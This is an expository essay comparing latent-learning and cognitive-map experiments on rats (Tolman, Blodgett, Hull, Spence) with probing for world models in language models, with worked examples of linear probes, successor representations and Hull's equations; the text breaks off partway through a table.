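# Latent learning and cognitive maps in rats as a precedent for finding world models in language models

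## Stimulus–response theory, cognitive maps and probes

Latent learning is learning that does not show in behaviour until a later goal or task makes it useful. The idea comes from maze experiments on rats, first published in 1929. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued from such experiments that a rat has a cognitive map. This is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another, and it can guide new routes or inferences. Since 2022, researchers have made a similar argument about artificial neural networks. They train a network to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game, and report that they can read other things from its internal states, including the position on the board, the location of a city and the relations within a family.

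In both cases a system is trained on one thing and seems to have learned another. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) even use Tolman's term for what they look for in a network. But the two cases raise different questions. A rat in a maze without food gets no reward for a correct turn, and the question is whether it learns anything at all. A network is corrected at every step of its training, so nobody doubts that it learns something. The question is what it learns, because the corrections are never explicitly about boards, maps or grandmothers.

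### The switchboard and the control room

In the typical experiment of Tolman's day, a psychologist put a hungry rat at the entrance of a maze about once a day and let it wander through true paths and blind alleys until it found food. Over the days, the rat entered fewer blind alleys and took less time, until it ran straight to the food in a few seconds. Tolman wrote in 1948 that all sides accepted these facts. They disagreed about what had changed inside the animal.

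Stimulus–response theorists held that learning strengthens some connections between stimuli and responses and weakens others. The stimuli include the sights, sounds and smells of the maze and signals from the rat's own gut and muscles. Each stimulus triggers a movement that brings the rat to new stimuli, until it reaches the food box. Tolman, an opponent of the theory, compared its view of the nervous system to a complicated telephone switchboard. Calls come in from the sense organs, messages go out to the muscles, and learning changes which lines are connected. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe Tolman's picture of a rat responding "helplessly" to one stimulus after another as a caricature. Still, the comparison shows what the theory leaves out. On this theory, a trained rat has something like a list that pairs each junction with a left or right turn, without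 any record of where the junctions lie in relation to one another.

Stimulus–response theorists disagreed about what strengthens a connection. Some thought it was how often the stimulus and response occur together. To reach the food, a rat must eventually take the correct turn at every junction, but it may miss any given blind alley. The stimuli at each junction therefore coincide more often with the correct turn than with any wrong one, and these theorists thought this was enough to strengthen the correct connection. Others thought it was need reduction. Food comes sooner after a correct turn than after a wrong one, and on this view the drop in hunger strengthens whatever connections were active just before it. An outcome that has this effect is called reinforcement. Some need-reduction theorists added that a bad outcome weakens the connections that precede it. *Place vs. Response Learning*,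 a history of the controversy, lists Edward Thorndike, Edwin Guthrie, Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull as the leading figures on the stimulus–response side.

Tolman compared the brain to a map control room. He agreed that stimuli bombard the rat and eventually lead to its movements, but he thought that the nervous system lets in only some of the stimuli and that the brain works these into "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment" (quoted in Matsui and Yanagawa, 2026, *Ambivalent Tolman*). The map shows routes, paths and the relations between places, and the rat's choice of movement depends on it.

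Such maps could differ in width. A strip map holds little more than one learned route to a goal, while a comprehensive map takes in a wider stretch of the surroundings. So long as nothing changes, a rat with a strip map runs the maze as well as a rat with a comprehensive one, and an observer cannot tell which it has. The difference comes out when the experimenter moves the starting point or changes the available routes. A comprehensive map may then still offer a way to the goal. (It may also be wrong. Tolman did not make accuracy part of the definition.)

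The larger dispute ran into the same difficulty, since stronger connections and a better map both predict fewer errors from day to day. Psychologists needed situations in which the two accounts predict different behavior, and Dolan and Dayan recount how the search for them led to experiments on learning without reinforcement. If need reduction strengthens connections, a maze that never holds food should teach a rat little about the way to the goal box. The frequency account's prediction is less clear, because it allows learning in an empty maze but gives no obvious reason why the learning should stay hidden until food arrives. A rat can have a cognitive map without using it, because it can know where a path leads and have no reason to go there.

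Tolman was nonetheless a member of the behaviourist school, which takes observable behaviour as the subject matter of psychology. In *A New Formula for Behaviorism*, Tolman (1922) objected to the version proposed by John Watson, the school's founder, because he thought an account of muscle contractions and gland secretions was mere physiology. But he was as strict as any behaviourist about private experience, and argued that if two people name and point to colours in the same way, introspection cannot reveal whether the colours feel different to them. For him, what a chair means to someone is the set of actions it prompts, such as sitting or kneeling on it.

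Tolman's idea of cognitive maps grew out of this programme. He explained behaviour by intervening variables, internal quantities that a theorist defines through their links to observable events. His opponents did too. Hull's equations had terms for habit strength and drive, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts. They therefore disagreed about which internal variables to admit, and whether any of them had to be organised like a map.

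Scholars still dispute how literally Tolman meant the map. Matsui and Yanagawa find his writing ambiguous. Early in his career, Tolman worried that readers would take his terms as too mentalistic, but late in his career he argued that psychology needed hypothetical constructs, whose meaning goes beyond the measurements linked to them. Matsui and Yanagawa think the cognitive map is best read as having begun as an instrument for describing the causal structure of behaviour, with no commitment to a representation in the head. A claim that a neural network has a map can be just as ambiguous. It can mean that the network behaves as if it had one or that particular numbers inside it encode one. Tolman had mainly the rat's behaviour to go on, whereas anyone with access to a network's parameters can record every number it computes.

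### Next-token prediction and hidden states

A sequence model is a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and a language model is a sequence model for text. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next place. The training procedure then looks up which token really came next and adjusts the model's parameters so as to reduce the loss:

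loss = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Suppose each word in the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is one token. A model that gives "France" a probability of 0.5 after "of" has a loss of 0.69 on that token (using natural logarithms), and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss depends only on this probability, so a model that memorised the sentence and a model that consulted an internal map of Europe would get the same score if they gave "France" the same probability.

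A language model computes hidden states as it turns tokens into probabilities. It starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token and updates it through a series of layers. The hidden state h is the vector at a given position in the text and a given layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer can also fetch information from earlier positions, so the vector at "of" may carry information about Paris. The model computes its prediction from the vectors at the last layer. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined Llama-2 models. Each vector in these models has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size, and engineers don't decide what any of those numbers should stand for.

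Sceptics sometimes respond to claims that a language model has a map by saying that it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call this kind of reply the "Re-description Fallacy". It restates what the model does without explaining how. It would have been just as true to say that a rat only runs to the food, and Tolman and Hull could both have agreed with that.

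### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property from a model's hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied probes to image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. To look for geography in a language model, a researcher runs thousands of place names through the trained model and saves the hidden state at the last token of each name. The researcher then keeps the model's parameters fixed, fits a probe to the true coordinates of some of the places, and tests it on the rest.

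The simplest probe is linear:

predicted property = W·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, W contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b so that the predictions come close to the true values.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the model produced h = (3, 1) for Paris and h = (1, −2) for Dakar. With W = (10, 5) and b = 14, the predicted latitude of Paris is 10 × 3 + 5 × 1 + 14 = 49 degrees north. For Dakar it is 10 × 1 + 5 × (−2) + 14 = 14 degrees north. The weights (5, 3), with b = −16, give longitudes of 2 degrees east for Paris and 17 degrees west for Dakar. All four predictions are within a degree of the true values.

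That proves very little, because two weights and a constant can always fit two cities exactly. The test is a city left out of the fitting. If the model produces h = (2, 2) for Bordeaux, the same weights place it at 44 degrees north on the Greenwich meridian, about 100 kilometres from its true position. A few hundred more such successes would be good evidence that the two numbers carry information about location. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples far more easily, so testing it on places left out of the fitting matters even more.

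When a property has categories, such as whether a square on a board is black, white or empty, the probe computes a score for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Some researchers use nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. A linear probe can do little computing of its own, so its success is better evidence of what the hidden state contains.

Even then, success establishes a correlation but not whether the model uses the information, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the toy example, a researcher could shift the hidden state for Paris in the direction that lowers the predicted latitude and see whether the model then describes Paris as farther south.

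### What counts as a world model

A world model here means an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. In a board game, the states are the positions and the changes are what each move does to the board. The definition requires that the system use the representation, because a network might represent the position but choose its next move by some other means.

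The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality on which to try out actions before taking them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names both Craik and Tolman as forerunners of the present debate. Researchers still use the term "world model" in different ways. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, it usually means a learned predictor of the next state and reward that the program can use for planning. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that people now also apply the term to video generators that do not explicitly represent actions. A vision researcher may therefore judge a world model by how its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that results from such papers may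 not be comparable.

For work on hidden states, the most exact proposal comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives about it, and f₁ the part of the network's computation that leads to the hidden state. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as a robot's position on a floor plan. The hidden state contains a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear probe, satisfies

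g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. Reading the description off the network then gives the same answer as reading it off the world.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. They call a world model learned only if an equally simple probe cannot recover the description from the raw input, since otherwise it was already present in the data. They call it emergent only if an equally simple probe cannot recover it from the output, where the task itself might have forced it to appear. They call it causal if it helps determine some varying aspect of the network's output. Accurate prediction alone does not make something a world model. A table listing the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe would predict perfectly, but they see nothing helpful in calling it a model of the game.

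Their definition covers states but leaves out how actions change them, so a network can meet it and still lack a world model in the fuller sense. Gurnee and Tegmark are similarly cautious, describing representations of place and time as "basic ingredients" of a world model.

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has proposed a scale that includes such partial cases. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains it using the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. Next is a map, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun, and then an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, which can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. At the top is a simulator, and only it can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Tolman's strip map would be near the bottom of this scale because it shows only how to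 reach the food by the usual route.

The rat experiments come first. They cover mazes without food, a choice between food and water, blocked routes, place learning, and the search for the map in the brain. The network cases start with the board game Othello, where researchers know every position exactly. They then cover geography and family relations in language models, route-finding with detours, and direct tests of latent learning.

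## Rats that learned a maze before it held food

Hugh Blodgett, who worked in Tolman's department at Berkeley, published the first latent-learning experiment in 1929. His maze had six units, each with a true path and a blind alley, and one-way doors kept the rats from going back the way they had come. Hungry rats went through it once a day. One group found food in the end box from the first day. A second group first found food there on the seventh day, and a third group on the third day. Until then, the rats in these two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

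The rats that found food from the start learned the maze in the usual way. *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of the field by Croake (1973), reports that the rats that had to wait a week entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had been fed from the start. Errors also fell steeply in the group that first found food on the third day. Blodgett concluded that the rats had been learning while they ran to an empty box, and he called this latent learning.

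Tolman and his colleague Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day, another never found any, and a third found food only from day 11 on. The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-fed rats also improved over the 17 days, "but not by much", according to the caption of a textbook graph (Macmillan, *Latent Learning*). The late-fed rats did about the same as the never-fed rats until they found the food. A day later they ran the maze as well as the always-fed rats, as another graph of the data shows (Macmillan, *Latent learning of a maze*). They then did slightly better than the always-fed rats (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*).

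### What the sudden drop implies

Ormrod explains that if rats learn only through reinforcement, the late-fed group should have begun to learn on day 11 and then improved as slowly as the always-fed group had in its first days. By day 12 the late-fed rats had eaten in the maze once. The always-fed rats had also eaten there once by their second day, and they had barely begun to improve, so a single meal can't have taught the late-fed rats the maze. Unlike the always-fed rats on their second day, the late-fed rats had already made ten runs to an empty box, so they must have learned most of what they knew on those runs.

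Tolman distinguished learning, which is what an animal acquires, from performance, which is what it does on a given day. On his view, food mainly affects performance, because it gives the rat a reason to use what it already knows. Ormrod goes further and infers that the late-fed rats had learned just as much in the first ten days as the always-fed rats. The errors support the weaker claim that the late-fed rats had learned enough to avoid about as many blind alleys.

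The result was also a problem for Edwin Guthrie's theory that a response becomes attached to a stimulus simply by occurring with it. Philip Jensen's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), works out that under this theory never-fed rats should have run as well as fed ones, because a rat always leaves each unit of the maze by the true path, whether or not there is food at the end. In fact, the never-fed rats did much worse.

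But a rat could have done all this without a map. If it had stored only a list of turns, as stimulus–response theory allows, its errors would have dropped just as suddenly once food gave it a reason to hurry. The experiments are good evidence that the rats learned the maze before it held food, but much weaker evidence about whether they learned a map or a list of turns.

Other laboratories mostly found the same drop. Croake lists eight experiments that used Blodgett's design. Six had positive results, including Blodgett's own, and two failed, one by Reynolds in 1945 and one by Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Croake suspects that the food caused the failures, because Blodgett gave wet mash to rats that were hungry and thirsty, while the two failed replications used dry food. Reynolds's rats had also run other mazes before. These explanations came after the results were known, but they suggest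 that the effect depends on details of the procedure.

### Whether the empty maze was really unrewarding

The never-fed rats also improved slightly, so reinforcement theorists could reply that something in the maze might have been rewarding them. In 1951, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let hungry rats explore it for two days without food or water. When they put the rats at the entrance afterward, the rats tended to avoid the blind alleys and take the true path, though they had never eaten there. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that getting out of a blind alley was itself a reward.

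They also had an explanation for the sudden drop, which Philip Jensen considers the best that reinforcement theorists had to offer. In the empty maze the rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the true path than of entering the blind alley. When it finds food, the sights and smells of the maze come to arouse an additional drive, and drive multiplies habit. Suppose the two habits have strengths of 5 and 4. With a drive of 1, the true path is ahead by only 1 point, and the rat still makes many errors. If food raises the drive to 4, the lead grows to 4 points and the errors fall abruptly, even though neither habit has changed. (Hull, too, later added a term for incentive to his theory.)

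Even if this ingenious reply is right, the rats still learned something about the correct turns before they found any food, and food then changed how they used what they had learned. The remaining dispute is whether the learning itself needed some other, less obvious reward.

One possible reward before food appeared in the maze is removal from it. The review *Tell me why* (2024) describes this as a small reward for Tolman and Honzik's never-fed rats. Another is the meal that Blodgett's rats got in their home cages. Both followed every run, however many blind alleys the rat had entered, but a rat that made fewer errors would have got out sooner, which could have favoured the true path a little. The meal is a less plausible explanation because it came after a delay of two hours, so a few minutes in a blind alley would have made almost no difference. Neither reward changed on the day food appeared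 in the maze, so they could explain the slow improvement before that day, but they could explain the drop in errors only with something like MacCorquodale and Meehl's multiplication.

A better test ensures that removal from the maze doesn't favour the goal. Croake describes one that Buxton ran in 1940 with a maze of 12 T-shaped units. Buxton let rats explore the maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at various points, and by day they ate in their cages. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in the food box, where it had never found food before, and moved it to the start of the maze. The rats that had explored found their way back to the food better than rats that hadn't. Neither removal nor the meals in their cages had any regular connection with the food box, so neither could have taught them the way there.

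Philip Jensen argues that free exploration also allows a fairer comparison. In Blodgett's design, fed and unfed rats may differ in hunger and handling as well as in what they have learned. When the rats only explore, the experimenter can give a control group the same number of hours in another maze. Haney did something similar in 1931, letting his rats explore the maze for 72 hours over four nights while control rats spent the nights in a rectangular corridor without blind alleys. When both groups then spent 18 days running the maze for food, the explorers started with half as many errors and kept their advantage throughout.

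None of this rules out MacCorquodale and Meehl's own suggestion, that escaping from blind alleys was rewarding, because the explorers had plenty of blind alleys to escape from. Philip Jensen tested the role of blind alleys in three experiments. In the first, rats explored a maze with six Y-shaped junctions for six hours, and later learned the way to food faster than control rats. In the second, he blocked off the blind alleys during exploration, and the advantage disappeared. It was also absent in the third, where every passage was open and many routes led to the food. Jensen proposed that a blind alley loses its attraction once a rat has spent time confined there. On this view, the rat needs neither a map nor a reward to start avoiding it.

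His experiments show that a rat can gain from exploring a maze for reasons that have little to do with maps, but they are weak evidence that rats learn nothing else. The second experiment split 21 rats between two groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The rats that explored beforehand had also never seen the blind alleys they would later have to avoid. If nearly every passage leads to the food, knowing the layout can't save a rat many steps.

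Textbooks have often made the case sound simpler than this. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. He objects to two of their claims, that the experiments unequivocally proved that learning needs no reinforcement and that only a cognitive map can explain the results. He is right to reject the second, and we can specify how much simpler than a map an adequate explanation could be.

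### A table of expected visits

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation. This is a table of how often an animal can expect to visit each later place after making a given choice, and it contains nothing about reward. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, define each entry as

M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

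Here s is the present place, a is the choice made there, and s′ is a place the animal might reach later. The term 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) equals 1 if the animal is at s′ after t + 1 moves and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all the paths the animal might take. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less.

A separate list, R, holds the reward at each place. The value of a choice is the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by the reward at the place visited:

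Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′), summed over all places s′

Consider a junction where the left path leads to the goal box and the right path leads into a blind alley, from which the rat has to return to the junction. The run ends at the goal. The rat chooses at random, and the discount is 0.9. Going left counts as 1 discounted visit to the goal, because the goal is the very next place. Call the figure for going right x. The rat uses up one move going into the alley and another coming back, so whatever follows counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its usual amount. At the junction it then has an even chance of going left, which counts as 1, and of going right again, which counts as x. So

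x = 0.81 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x)

and x is about 0.68.

As long as the goal box is empty, the rat multiplies both figures by zero, so left and right are worth the same and its behaviour doesn't show that it knows the difference. If it finds food worth 5, left is immediately worth 5 and right about 3.4, even though the table hasn't changed. In this model, learning changes M, while performance depends on both M and R.

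We can add an earlier junction, where left leads to the junction just described and right leads into another blind alley. A one-way door stops the rat from going back from the later junction to the earlier one. The average figure at the later junction is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.84. Going left at the earlier junction takes one more move, so it counts as 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.76 visits to the goal. The same reasoning as for the first blind alley gives about 0.51 for going right.

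A useful comparison is a learner that stores only the value of each choice. All its values start at zero. After every move, it sets the value of its last choice to the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the best value available at the place it has reached.

| Choice | Expected goal visits | Value while the goal is empty | Value after one meal worth 5 | One-step reward learner after one meal |
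|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later junction, left | 1.00 | 0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Later junction, right | 0.68 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Earlier junction, left | 0.76 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Earlier junction, right | 0.51 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |

After one meal, the rat with a table of visits prefers the correct turn at both junctions. The one-step learner has changed only its last choice before the food, because when it passed the earlier junction it had no reason to think that anything good lay ahead. It corrects the earlier junction on its next run. In a maze with 14 junctions, it would need 14 meals before the food affected its choice at the first of them, and Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats had only seven meals in the maze altogether. (A learner that replays its memories between runs can be much faster.)

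The rat can fill in the table without finding food. After each move, it compares the visits it expected with a new estimate, based on where it has arrived and the visits it expects from there. It then moves the old entry part of the way towards the new estimate. Suppose the entry for reaching the goal by going left starts at 0, and each visit to the empty goal box moves it halfway to 1. The first visit raises the entry to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. The rat learns by correcting its predictions of places, somewhat as a language model learns by correcting its predictions of tokens.

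A table like this is much less than a comprehensive map. It doesn't record where each move leads, so it is hard to use for comparing routes, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. Its values also depend on the rat's habits. The figure of 0.68 is correct only for a rat that chooses at random, and it would be higher for a rat that usually went left.

### Exploration that ended at the goal

This dependence on habits leads to a prediction about rats. If the table records where a rat tends to end up, then the way it explores an empty maze should affect how quickly it learns later. In 1946 Karn and Porter let one group of rats explore a maze on five consecutive days and ended each trial when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for just as long, but the experimenters took these rats out from wherever they happened to be. Once there was food, the rats whose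 exploration had ended at the future goal learned fastest. The free explorers came next, ahead of rats that had never explored the maze. (Menezes and colleagues credit this experiment to "Karn and Munn" in their text, but the paper they cite is by Karn and Porter.)

It is unclear how firm the finding is. Menezes and colleagues write that exploration ending at the goal helped significantly more than free exploration, while Croake describes the same paper's results as in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

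Sutherland and Linggard found similar evidence in 1982, using a pool in which rats have to find a platform hidden under the water. Beforehand, some rats repeatedly visited the platform's future location, others visited a wrong location, and the rest swam in a different pool in another room. The rats that already knew the right location were easily the fastest to learn. Those that knew the wrong one were at first slower than the rats new to the pool, but overtook them soon after finding the platform. They seem to have learned something useful about the pool as well as a misleading destination.

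Menezes and colleagues simulated a 14-unit T-maze like Tolman's and an open square grid, using a neural network to estimate the expected visits. Their agents had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal, while control agents had only the rewarded trials. Once the reward appeared, the agents that had explored learned faster than the controls. Those whose exploration had ended at the empty goal learned fastest, and free explorers needed more trials. In one version of the grid, agents whose exploration had ended in the wrong place did worse than the controls on the first few rewarded trials, much like Sutherland and Linggard's rats.

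When exploration had ended at the goal, the networks' expected visits near the goal resembled those of an agent trained with reward, even before there was any reward. The researchers repeated the simulation with Dyna-DQN, which learns values from replayed experience and doesn't use a successor representation. With that method, the way an agent explored made no such difference. This is some evidence that the effect comes from the table of visits rather than from reward learning in general.

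The simulation may also help explain why the never-fed rats improved. In the simulated mazes, errors fell slightly while the goal was still empty. Menezes and colleagues suggest that the agents came to expect to be at the goal more often because trials ended there. The network's reward estimates were also slightly off zero, which was enough to tip some choices towards the goal. If rats have a similar slight preference for the end box, they could improve slowly without any real reward. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether a rat's brain makes such errors in estimating reward.

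An extra replay step makes the model's match with the rats less impressive. Rats in such experiments usually spend a short time shut in the goal box. To imitate this, the researchers had their agents replay a step from the goal to itself, which raised the expected number of visits to the goal from locations throughout the maze. They did this when trials ended at the goal but not during free exploration, so the extra replay could account for part of the advantage of ending at the goal. Menezes and colleagues concede that the step is unconventional and report that without it, learning was slower and less stable or failed altogether. Even without it, agents that had explored the T-maze began to improve earlier than the controls, so latent learning in the model doesn't depend entirely on the extra replay.

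The model also makes a prediction about one-way doors that nobody seems to have tested on rats. In 1933 Daub let rats explore a maze without such doors and found that they later learned it faster than newcomers, as long as it still had no doors. When he added doors for the test, the newcomers did almost as well as the explorers. Doors stop a rat from retracing its steps, which probably makes the maze so much easier that earlier knowledge hardly matters. Daub never tried the reverse, with doors during exploration and none afterwards. In the simulation, agents with a successor representation that explored with doors mastered a maze they otherwise failed to learn within the time limit. Exploring with doors made no difference to the Dyna-DQN agents.

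Even if rats behaved this way, they might still store more than expected visits. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) simulates latent learning with something much closer to a map. Its agent stores its position relative to the walls it has found and updates this as it moves, even before it finds any reward. Once it finds one, it can work out how to get there from behind a wall, even from places it has never visited, which have no entries in a simple table of visits. Blodgett's maze had one starting point and one path to the food, so this agent and one that stores only expected visits could behave the same way there.

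## The food-and-water maze and the replies of stimulus–response theory

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, built a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats ate and drank their fill before each day's runs. They ran because the experimenters moved them from the end box to a living cage with other rats after every run. Each rat made four runs a day, two to each side, for seven days.

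The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left. Both differences were statistically significant. Tolman thought this was probably the best demonstration of latent learning, though he knew it only from an unpublished manuscript that Spence had sent him. Spence was an unlikely source because he was a leading stimulus–response theorist. In a memoir of him, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes his correspondence with Clark Hull as perhaps the most important in the history of the psychology of learning.

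The result is hard to explain with a theory of rewarded turns. By the end of training, each rat had turned left 14 times and right 14 times, with the same mild reward after every run, so the two habits should have been equally strong. Hunger might make a rat run faster, but on this theory it wouldn't make the rat turn left. A general preference for one side doesn't explain the result either, because rats that preferred the right would have chosen correctly when thirsty and wrongly when hungry.

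Using sated rats also ruled out a subtler explanation. Hull thought that hunger and thirst produce distinctive internal sensations, and that a turn can become connected to a sensation just as it can to a light or a smell. A rat could then learn to turn left when hungry without knowing that food is on the left. Spence and Lippitt's rats had never been hungry or thirsty in the maze, so they could not have formed such a connection there.

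Rats can learn to turn one way when hungry and the other way when thirsty, but they may take a very long time. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, describes an experiment that Hull published in 1933, in which two routes led to a single goal box. The rats had to take one route on hungry days, when the box held food, and the other on thirsty days, when it held water. They needed 25 training periods of eight days each before they got 80 per cent of their first runs right. Two years later, Leeper gave each route its own box, one with food and one with water. A hungry rat that took the wrong route now found the water, and could learn where it was. Leeper's rats learned much faster, reaching about the same standard in a single eight-day period, though separate boxes may also have made the routes easier to tell apart.

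Spence and Lippitt's rats needed only a simple map, with food on the left and water on the right. A table of expected visits could hold this information and guide the rat's choice, as long as a separate list of rewards changed with the rat's needs. If a hungry rat values food at 5 and water at 0, and a thirsty rat does the reverse, the same table sends them to opposite sides.

Croake adds that rats that had favoured the food side during training were tested thirsty, and those that had favoured the water side were tested hungry. To choose correctly, they had to go against their own preferences, which makes the result more impressive. But Croake also reports that when the experimenters swapped the rats' needs the next day, the rats failed to change sides. In the first test, a hungry rat that went left had found food while it was hungry. That single reward may have outweighed what it knew about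 the water.

Other laboratories mostly found the same effect in sated rats. Meehl and MacCorquodale gave their rats 40 training runs in a T-shaped maze with another turn at the end of each arm, and these rats did change sides when their needs changed. Croake suspects that the extra turns made the two sides easier to distinguish. Kendler found no effect in 1947, but he tested only 12 rats. In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite compared sated rats that found food on both of their daily runs with sated rats that found it on only one. Both groups later went to the food when hungry, and they did equally well. If seeing food had been a hidden reward, the rats that saw it twice as often should have done better, although a small difference would have been easy to miss.

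### Rats that trained thirsty

The results were much less consistent when rats trained with one need and took the test with another. Spence and Lippitt tried this too, in an experiment published in 1946. The rats were thirsty during training, and by the end about 95 per cent of them took the way to the water. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, they kept going to the water, even though there was food on the other side. (Croake dates this experiment to 1940, apparently confusing it with the one on sated rats.)

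Stimulus–response theory explains this failure easily. Every trip to the water had reduced the rats' thirst and strengthened the turn that led there, while the food had satisfied no need. But the rats may have known where the food was and failed to use this knowledge because of a strong habit. Walker tested this in 1951. He trained thirsty rats in a diamond-shaped maze until 95 per cent chose the water side, then removed the water from the maze for seven days while the rats were still thirsty. Their choices drifted to an even split. When he then made them hungry, they chose the food side more often than chance would predict, so they had evidently learned something about the food while ignoring it.

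Gleitman's results are less encouraging. His thirsty rats had food on one side and nothing on the other, so no habit of going to water could interfere. Once hungry, they chose the food side more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Croake objects that these rats had no time to get used to the apparatus beforehand.

Croake's main explanation for the failures is that a strong need distracts the rat. A thirsty rat that finds food is still thirsty, and may pay the food little attention. A 1952 experiment by Bendig suggests that distraction depends on whether the need goes unmet. Bendig put 23 well-fed rats in a flooded T-maze, where they had to swim to a dry platform at either end, and only one platform had food. These rats urgently needed to get out of the water, but both platforms met that need, which may have left them free to notice the food. Their later choices clearly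 showed that they had learned where the food was.

### How often experiments found latent learning

Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951, when it already ran to 76 references by Philip Jensen's count, and sorted the experiments into four designs. Croake later used the same four designs for his own count of successes and failures:

| Design | Found latent learning | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs through a maze without food, then food | 6 | 2 |
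| Free exploration of an empty maze, then food | 9 | 2 |
| Sated rats in a maze with food or water, then hunger or thirst | 6 | 2 |
| Hungry or thirsty rats in a maze with something they don't need, then a change of need | 6 | 11 |

Croake counts latent learning in 21 of the 27 experiments with the first three designs, but in only 6 of the 17 in which rats had one need during training and another during the test. The exact figures are unreliable. He counts Karn and Porter's experiment as a success while reporting that its results were not significant, groups an experiment with hungry rats in an empty maze with those on sated rats, and lists Walker's 1951 paper as both a success and a failure. Correcting these entries would still leave a lower success rate for the last design than for the others.

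Rats were more likely to succeed after a change of need if they had free choices in training, came into contact with the reward they didn't need, and went through a period like Walker's, when their old reward was missing. Christie also found that rats could switch from hunger to thirst more easily than from thirst to hunger. When he first gave them practice on a separate runway, they managed both switches. Thirst may be the stronger need, so that a rat trained while thirsty keeps going to the water bottle.

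### Hull's two equations

In 1943 Hull expressed the strength of a tendency to respond, which he called reaction potential, as drive multiplied by habit strength:

E = D × H, where H = 1 − 10^(−iN)

Drive, D, increases with the time since the animal last ate or drank. Habit strength, H, depends on N, the number of reinforced trials, and on i, the animal's rate of learning. Hull once measured i at 0.0305, according to the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*. With this value, habit strength is 0.07 after one reinforced trial, 0.50 after ten and 0.75 after twenty, and never exceeds 1. In this version of the theory, larger rewards also build stronger habits.

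With these numbers, one meal adds at most 0.07 to the strength of a habit. If the rats are no hungrier than before, the equation can't produce an overnight drop in their errors.

Hull's 1952 theory included a separate term for incentive, K, which is larger for a larger reward:

E = D × K × H

He also stopped making habit strength depend on the size of the reward. Any effective reinforcement now strengthened a habit by the same amount, so ten exits from an empty maze could build as strong a habit as ten meals, if getting out counted as reinforcement.

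To see how this produces a sudden improvement, suppose a rat has left an empty maze ten times. By Hull's formula, its habit of taking the true path is 0.50. Suppose its habit of entering a blind alley is slightly weaker, at 0.42. Let D be 10, and let K be 0.1 while the only reward is getting out and 1 after a meal. Hull also assumed that reaction potential fluctuates from moment to moment. For simplicity, suppose these fluctuations change the true path's lead over the blind alley by a random amount between −1 and +1, with every value equally likely. The rat then takes the true path with probability (1 + lead) / 2.

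| Rat | True-path habit | Blind-alley habit | K | Lead of true path | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, no food yet | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 54% |
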